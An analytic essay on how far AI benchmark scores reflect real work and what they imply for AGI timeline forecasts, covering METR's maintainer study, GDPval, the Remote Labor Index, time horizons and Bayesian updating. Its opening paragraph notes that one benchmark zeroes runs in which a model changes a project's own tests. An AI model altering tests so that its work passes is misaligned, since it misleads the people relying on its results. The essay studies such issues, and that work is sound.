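*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a secret test for programming. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote 100 new tasks for 87 open-source projects in 11 languages, and 76 of the tasks remain private. Most start from versions of the code dated August or September 2026, and the engineers never published their solutions. The median request is 148 words, and the median solution changes 471 lines. Models get partial credit, but a run scores zero if it breaks certain basic rules, such as the rule against changing a project's own tests.

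Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a significant difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the low scores are partly a result of the design, as with HLE. Toptal also has a commercial interest in showing that benchmarks need expert authors.

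The differences between models are more informative than their absolute scores. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written coding tasks, Opus 5.5, Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all score between 71.4% and 72.3%. On the new tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 40.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 32% and 34%, about half as much as Opus 5.5. The two Flash models earned full credit in fewer than 4% of their runs.

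Developers may have trained those two models on tasks like DeepSWE's, producing gains that carried over poorly to other tasks. Or DeepSWE might have a ceiling not far above 72%, which would hide real differences in general coding ability. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the DeepSWE tasks that all four models fail are sound. Either way, a forecaster who saw only the DeepSWE scores would have greatly overestimated how well the two weaker models handle unfamiliar software.

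Outside programming, some of the lowest scores come from car repair. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports a November 2026 comparison by Partly, a company that sells an AI model for repair shops. The best general model named the exact variant for 4 cars in 20 when given the car's identification number and access to the web. The models were also asked what was missing from a repair plan, and their suggestions were compared with the work the shop later added. Gemini 4 Argon's suggestions matched 17% of the time, Astra's 15% and Claude Fable 5.2's 12%. Astra had scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond.

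Partly ran this test on its own product, which has access to licensed manufacturer data and did better than the general models on every task. A general model without access to the right catalogue will fail to identify a car however well it reasons, so the result on variants may mostly reflect missing information. Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the repair planning result, but expert estimators rarely agree on repair plans, and only 37% of the suggestions from Partly's model matched. Rerunning the test with the same catalogues available to the general models would show how much of the gap comes from missing data.

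## From passing tests to doing real work unaided

Programmers rarely accept a change to their software just because it passes the tests. They also want code that other people can read and maintain, in the same style as the rest of the project. METR therefore asked maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would accept patches that models had written for the benchmark, and published the answers in March 2026.

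### What maintainers would merge

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged into their code. METR did not tell them which patches came from people. In its main analysis, METR counted AI patches that failed the tests as failures and used the maintainers' reviews only for those that passed, because it had found in a small check that the tests rarely rejected a good patch.

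The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, probably more because of differences in taste or changing standards than because of bad code. METR treats 68% as the score that good work would get and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted score is

34 / 68 = 50%

The baseline comes from just 47 patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. With that margin, the adjusted score of 50% could be as low as 42% or as high as 62%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

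On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, these figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The standard error is less than three points, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

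The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the reported problem properly. The maintainers judged Claude Opus 4 barely better than 3.7 Sonnet, because many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

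The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, noticed that the patches rarely broke other code, and told the trade publication LeadDev that the projects may have too few tests. More thorough tests would catch some of the bad patches. This would narrow the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates by lowering the scores, without making the models more useful.

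METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the developers' estimates of how long each SWE-bench repair would take a person.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
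| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench has a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate. But the maintainers' horizons are much shorter for all the models except the oldest. If the overstatement stayed at about sixfold, as it was for Sonnet 4.5, it would delay any given milestone by 2.6 doublings, or about a year at the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic used. A growing overstatement would matter much more to a forecast.

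METR found that the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores did, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When METR included only models that held the record at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's tasks, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak.

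The study also gave each model only one attempt, with no chance to respond to a maintainer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches several times. METR says that better prompting and some feedback would probably fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR used a single harness and tested no model released after Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

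### Working code that still needs finishing

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), did count missing tests. Its human patches were also much larger, averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the maintainer study. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. One task was to write a function that cuts text at given positions without splitting any visible character, such as a family emoji, which a computer stores as several joined symbols.

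The model's code passed the programmers' tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One was missing part of the core function, an omission the programmers' tests did not detect.

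METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by people who didn't write the code. If they are about right, a patch that fails an all-or-nothing review could still save a programmer time, as long as reading and checking it took less than about 50 minutes, the difference between the two times.

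METR tested whether AI saves experienced open-source developers time by randomly allowing or forbidding it on tasks they chose themselves. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the results probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer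 measure by how much.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

Outside programming, two benchmarks compare AI's work with a professional's, and their results differ widely. The 1,320 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Brand and Burnham describe one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote. The model gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must find the relevant health standards online. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

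GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of these comparisons by February 2026, including 14 percentage points from ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These are OpenAI's own results on its own benchmark.

Newer models haven't always improved on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version, GDPval-AA, that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra may have done worse because it stopped sooner, taking 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45.

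The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

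| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The October figure comes from Scale Labs' list of leaderboards. The November figure comes from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, whose *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that the next best model was still at 21.3%. The best result rose from six projects to 99 in about a year. Fable 5.2's score is more than double the 20% that Marcus had set as an upper limit for the earlier Claude Mythos.

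GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the comparisons on GDPval but matched the freelancer on only 6.3% of the RLI projects. Most GDPval tasks call for research and writing, which suit a language model, while RLI has more drawing, animation and music. In one RLI project, the freelancer spent a reported 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations from a few photographs. Models are weaker at visual work, and on RLI they have to do it with free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop, because those programs won't run on the organisers' Linux machines. Missing context probably doesn't explain the gap, since the model gets everything it needs at the start on both benchmarks.

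Brand and Burnham also thought the greater length of RLI projects made them harder. But models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, according to the July results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon would therefore be a poor summary of what models can do across remote work as a whole.

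Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. At first, models had an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent, acting as a demanding client, also checked the work against the brief and sent it back for revision. Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 4% even with more time and software, so those two changes probably explain little of the rise. The second agent and the larger budgets may explain more, and running Opus 4.5 again with both would show how much.

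The organisers also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge, which they tuned to agree with people about older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software, which AI agents still do badly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could have shown that they were improving, but it would have exaggerated the improvement several times over.

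### Research and large software projects

In research, other researchers can judge the result in place of a client. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged both results and rejected them.

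Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if agents produced acceptable research half the time, both attempts would fail one time in four. The original authors also had their own idea of how to answer each question, which helped them spot weak arguments but could have made them harder to satisfy. The division between engineering and research is more informative than the number of failures. It agrees with Anthropic's own tests, in which models made training code run far faster but rarely improved on a researcher's good decisions.

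AI companies' reports about their own work are more favourable. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This figure is relevant to the objection that passing a test proves little, because merged code is code that a company has decided to use. But it doesn't show how often Claude's attempts succeed. If Anthropic merged 1,000 changes and Claude wrote 800 of them, Claude might have needed 1,000 attempts or 4,000. Engineers could also have corrected Claude's work along the way, which METR's maintainers could not do. The 80% figure is therefore compatible with METR's results, even for the same model.

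The port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, demonstrates scale more clearly. AI agents directed by one engineer rewrote it in another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, so this too is a company's report about its own product. As in the MirrorCode benchmark, the old program served as an unusually precise specification. Still, Bun is a large piece of real software, and a year earlier METR's reviewers could not merge any of the much smaller patches they looked at. The port may be a huge gain in productivity, but because an engineer directed the agents, it doesn't show that they could do the project alone.

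OpenAI reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. If the agents succeeded at a hypothetical 80% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% unaided. The intervention figure is also self-reported, but a company has less reason to exaggerate how much help its agents need. Its significance depends on what kind of help people gave. Answering a question about what the user wanted is part of ordinary delegation, but finding the agent's mistake is doing part of its work.

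Outside data can show whether agents are affecting employment, though not how independently they work. According to METR, Claude Code accounted for about 4% of all changes submitted to GitHub in early 2026. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) covers 34.8 million job postings by listed American companies. It measures a company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moves with total weekly agent use. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and the decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

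One would expect that pattern if senior staff had begun giving junior work to agents and checking the results. It could also arise if managers stopped hiring because they expected agents to improve, or if the share prices of companies that were cutting jobs anyway happened to move with agent use. After accounting for exposure to agents, Tsyvinski found no significant link with overall AI use. This makes general enthusiasm for AI a less likely cause but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

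### Is the gap closing?

It clearly is on freelance projects, at least for the best model. An automation rate of 41.3% still leaves 141 of the 240 projects below a professional standard, and the benchmark excludes work that involves talking to clients or waiting months for results. The Center for AI Safety's claim that the score doubles every three months fits the record so far, but a score of 41.3% can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%.

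Nobody appears to have repeated the maintainer study with 2026 models, so the best evidence on code comes from tests of the skills that METR's reviewers found lacking. Scale Labs lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1% on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, but at 67.0% on writing tests good enough for production software and 56.7% on refactoring. These scores aren't on a common scale, and the tasks may differ in difficulty. Still, they suggest that models have become much better at making code work than at the other things a maintainer wants, as one would expect from training on tasks that a program can grade.

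A model may fall short because it can't do the work, because nobody tells it what is wrong with its first attempt, or because it lacks information. Feedback could make a large difference. Suppose maintainers reject half of a model's patches, and each round of comments lets it repair half of those still rejected. After three rounds they would have accepted

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

of the patches. If the model simply couldn't see how to fix the remaining ones, further rounds would achieve nothing. The critic used for the RLI gave models this kind of help, and the organisers found that it improved the work. But the critic was itself an AI agent, so it could point out only the faults that it was able to see, and most projects still failed.

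Lack of ability is the more likely explanation where the instructions were complete but the result was still poor. When Scale Labs analysed failed RLI projects from the early models, the most common fault was amateurish quality, found in 45.6% of them. Another 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, such as videos that stopped too soon, which a model could have noticed by looking at its own work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks with checkable results, points to the same difficulty with finishing. Gemini 4 Carbon, its leader in late 2026, averaged 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks. If the score gives partial credit, as it appears to, the model did most of the work on many tasks it didn't complete.

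Missing information is only a limited explanation for the failures in METR's 2025 comparison. METR had checked that the instructions were clear and that the projects discussed their work in public, so the model could in principle have learned what they expected. In most jobs, however, workers learn what is expected by asking. Brand and Burnham note that neither GDPval nor the RLI allows this, since the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. HiL-Bench, another of Scale Labs' benchmarks, tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it. The leading model, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. Access to a client or colleague would therefore help agents only with the gaps they notice.

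## How saturation should change a forecast

After a forecaster has allowed for faulty questions, contamination and the gap between tests and real work, how far the remaining evidence should change their forecast depends on how much more likely that evidence is under one timeline than another. If these benchmarks would have saturated by 2026 whether AGI was five years away or fifty, their saturation is no reason to favour either timeline.

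### Working out an update

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, turns this into arithmetic. A forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the timeline is short) / P(evidence if it is long)

The numbers in the following example are invented. In 2023, forecaster A gives odds of 1 to 2 that AGI will arrive within ten years, which is a probability of 33%. A thinks the benchmarks have a 0.9 chance of saturating by 2026 if the timeline is short and a 0.6 chance if it is long. Once they saturate, the calculation is

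1/2 × 0.9/0.6 = 3/4

so the odds are 3 to 4 and the probability of a short timeline is 43%. The rise is modest because A expected saturation in either case. A failure to saturate would have told A more. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4, which would have cut the odds to 1 to 8 and the probability to 11%.

Forecaster B starts at odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. B thinks AI companies will train hard for any famous benchmark, however far off AGI is, so B gives saturation a 0.8 chance under both timelines. B's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and B stays at 20%. A and B agree about every score, but the gap between their forecasts has grown from 13 to 23 percentage points.

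Epoch AI contrasts the forecaster Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Someone with a timeline like Erdil's need not expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may think the scores are a poor guide to AGI. Epoch AI also analysed 421 people's forecasts of 2025 scores. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were no more accurate than the rest. The 2025 scores therefore gave little reason to move towards either group's view.

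Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Scores on different benchmarks rise together, so once the first of three benchmarks had saturated, A should have expected the other two to follow under either timeline, and their likelihood ratios would be close to 1. If A instead multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of the three, the probability of a short timeline would reach 63%, which is too high.

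### Steep starts and flat tops

To choose sensible likelihoods, a forecaster needs to know how fast scores rise when progress is ordinary. The way people build a test can make early gains look larger. Suppose test writers collect 100 questions, find that the best model answers 30 of them, and keep the other 70. That model now scores zero. A successor that could answer 40 of the original 100, including the same 30, gets 10 of the 70 right, so a 10-point gain on the original questions appears as a rise from zero to 14% on the final test.

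The score on questions that one model missed can rise even without any progress. If that model and a rival each answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, but only 24 of those are the same, the rival gets 6 of the 70 that the first model missed, or 9%, without being any better.

HLE's organisers kept only questions that several models had failed, so the first few points gained on it are weak evidence of how fast models are improving. This distortion shrinks as scores rise. In the example, a model that could answer 80 of the original 100 questions would score 71% on the 70 that remained. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified don't have this problem, because nobody screened their tasks against models.

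All three benchmarks do share the S-curve. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, each small gain in capability raises a score *s* in proportion to

*s*(1 − *s*)

which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.029 at 97%. The same improvement in a model therefore adds nearly nine times as many points in the middle of the curve as near the top. A steep middle doesn't show that progress has sped up, and a flat top doesn't show that it has stopped.

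A forecaster can try to straighten a benchmark's score curve by converting each score to its log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which rise steadily if capability does. On Vals AI's common harness for SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 54.4% to 76.4% during 2025 equals an increase of 1.0 in log-odds. The rise from 78.8% to 97.0% between February and July 2026 equals an increase of 2.2, although it covers fewer percentage points. Taken literally, these figures would mean that models improved more than twice as much in the later period.

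But the conversion magnifies small errors near the top. Going from 95% to 97% takes only ten more solved tasks, yet it counts for as much as going from 50% to 63%. Because some tests may be faulty and some solutions memorised, we can't tell from scores near the top how fast the models were improving.

### Forecasts of the scores

*AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. One of its authors later explained, in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), that "mid 2025" meant the end of August. The best score by then was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, which was less than a fifth of the expected gain. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's authors call this progress "surprisingly slow".

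*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) is more generous. It credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on 29 September and calls the forecast remarkably close. It also gives Opus 4.1 a score of 80% in August, where the scenario's authors count 74.5%. The higher score probably comes from letting the model make several attempts and submitting the best one. At the August deadline, the forecast was about 5 points too high if Opus 4.1 scored 80%, and about 10 points too high if it scored 74.5%.

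Comparing the scenario's other predictions with events put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but AI research had sped up less than predicted. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

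In August 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. By then they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the estimate. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. It didn't represent what all the authors expected, so delays against the schedule count most directly against that early median.

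The 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, which explains AI trends. Most of those who worked in AI had five years' experience or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
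|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of these benchmarks on which forecasters clearly expected too much. Some had reasoned that scores were on the steep part of the S-curve and would soon reach about 90%. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that faulty tasks had stopped models at 80%, partly because different models had together solved 87% of the tasks. Anthropic reported 93.9% the following April. Because scores rise quickly on the steep part of the curve, a forecast that was only a few months early had looked seven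 points too high.

The forecasters' biggest error was underestimating revenue by nearly half. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures don't fit his claim about usefulness well.

### Experts and crowds

Established experts have tended to underestimate future benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end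 of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five were solved. The 95% margin of error on that score is about 24 points either way. But FRI's earlier work found the same kind of underestimate on three other benchmarks, including the MATH competition problems.

Someone whose long timeline rested on slow benchmark progress should shorten it after results like these. FRI's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact only slightly. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

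Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) still gives median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups put the chance of that at 80%, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A panellist could be surprised by a coding score and still think AI was far from meeting that standard in most occupations.

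The median date on Anthony's Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later while scores were rising. It was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and 23 August 2028 by late July 2026.

The passing of time could explain all of the shift to a later median, without any loss of confidence among the forecasters. In August 2025 they had put 25% of their probability before 9 January 2026 and 50% before 19 April 2027, which by rough interpolation puts about 35% before late July 2026. When those months passed without a system that met the conditions, the midpoint of the remaining 65% fell somewhere between late 2028 and mid-2029. The actual median was slightly earlier, so the forecasters may even have become a little more confident. A high score on GPQA or SWE-bench Verified does not meet any of the question's conditions.

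### Two changes of mind

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened his timeline in August 2025 even though models were improving faster than before. At the start of that year he had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. If those arguments were right, he expected that by about August models would have an eight-hour time horizon and would have mostly saturated SWE-bench Verified without extra computing power at test time. Instead, GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and the best SWE-bench scores were around 75%.

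Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, which implies a likelihood ratio of roughly one half: the year's results were about half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not.

His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. The time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, against 210 days historically, which made him more confident that the trend would last. But he didn't expect automation to speed up research substantially until models could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. For that to happen by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, and he expected each doubling to take about 170. Even then, he thought full automation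 of research engineering would probably take more than another year.

Six months later he reversed most of this change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, and that of a slightly weaker milestone at 30%. The implied likelihood ratio of about 2 nearly cancels the earlier one.

SWE-bench Verified had not yet saturated when he changed his mind. New Claude and OpenAI models had beaten his expectations, and he had watched agents do very large programming jobs. On each of two of his own projects, agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code quality was low. The agents could write tests and keep correcting their work against them, so they could usually recover from a bad decision. He had expected the time horizon on jobs that are easy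 to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated it was about 20 times as long.

He doesn't think this ability alone would automate AI research, because much of that work needs expensive experiments or good judgement, and judgement is improving more slowly. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put full automation at around 2030 or 2031. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moves Kokotajlo's forecast earlier, with his median for automated coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028.

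### METR's time horizon

Both men relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which many forecasters prefer to test scores because it has a natural unit and no maximum of 100%. To estimate it, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to the time *t* that a skilled person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the horizon's doubling time at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. At the faster rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. A forecaster can extrapolate this trend, whereas it makes no sense to extrapolate a score that has reached 97% in the same way.

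The measure has now also reached its limit, because METR doesn't have enough long tasks to measure the best models. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower bound of 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make because each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work.

The forecast also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. At a doubling time of four months, a model that can do 16-hour tasks 80% of the time would come more than nine months after one that can do them half the time. Extending the curve that relates success rate to task length gives a 99% horizon of only a few minutes. This estimate is crude, but it helps explain why a model with a 16-hour horizon can't replace somebody for two working days.

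More attempts would only partly close the gap, because they can help only with tasks that a model sometimes completes. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks with a 50% success rate, a model always succeeds at a third, sometimes succeeds at a third and never succeeds at the rest.

He adds that METR's human testers are new to the code they work on. An employee who knew the code well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would make the model's horizon a tenth as long. If that were true of every task, it would delay any milestone by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. A fixed correction like this shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

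The horizon also depends on the type of task. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming problems. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is 20 times longer for large jobs that are easy to check, and two or three times shorter for tasks picked at random inside AI companies. METR found in its study of maintainers that automatic scoring can also lengthen the horizon.

Forecasters also disagree about how likely the trend is to accelerate. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that, before models mastered month-long tasks, accelerating growth would cut the horizon's doubling time to half of what Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt gave this a 10% to 15% chance.

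### Where the predictions differ

A result is most useful when people with different timelines expected different outcomes. METR (2025) and FRI looked for such results in a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They asked them to predict the pace and effects of AI in several hypothetical cases. Answers to such questions provide the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule, and people have to commit to them before they know the outcome.

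Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 differ widely. The median expert in FRI's spring survey predicted 3.4 hours, which Mythos Preview had nearly reached by May. If the horizon doubled every four months from then on, it would be about 12 hours by the end of the year. A model of progress at *AI 2027*'s pace predicts about three working weeks, which would require a doubling every month and a half. A result near 12 hours would count against both the median expert forecast and *AI 2027*'s pace, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure it.

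Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can also be tested on a known date. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that the prediction was wrong. He expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that models would complete day-long engineering tasks more than half the time. If companies no longer needed their researchers by then, that would count against his own forecast of a later date.

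The case for short timelines also implies that progress will speed up as AI does more of the research. In an early test of this described by Wiblin, Mythos Preview made six months' normal progress in three months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress then returned to its old rate for the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin suspects that the jump came from training a much larger model. Two data points can't settle this, but people who expect rapid self-improvement should predict further gains above the trend without another jump in model size, while those who expect limited computing power to hold research back should predict the old rate even after AI writes nearly all the code.

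The camps disagree most about messy work, and nobody has a good way to tell whether models are catching up on it, because tasks with clear goals and tasks without them are rarely scored on the same scale. Researchers could make two versions of the same projects, one with full instructions and one in which the model has to find out what the client wants, and test each new generation of models on both. The gap between the two scores should narrow if models are gaining a general ability, and stay as wide as before if their gains come mainly from training on tasks that a program can grade.

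Wiblin would also change his mind if the businesses that Andon Labs has put under AI management became profitable. The bank balance of its Stockholm café fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and that of its San Francisco shop fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. These losses are weak evidence against short timelines, because most new cafés run by people fail too. Anyone who thinks models can do only well-specified tasks would find it much harder to explain a steady profit against human competitors.
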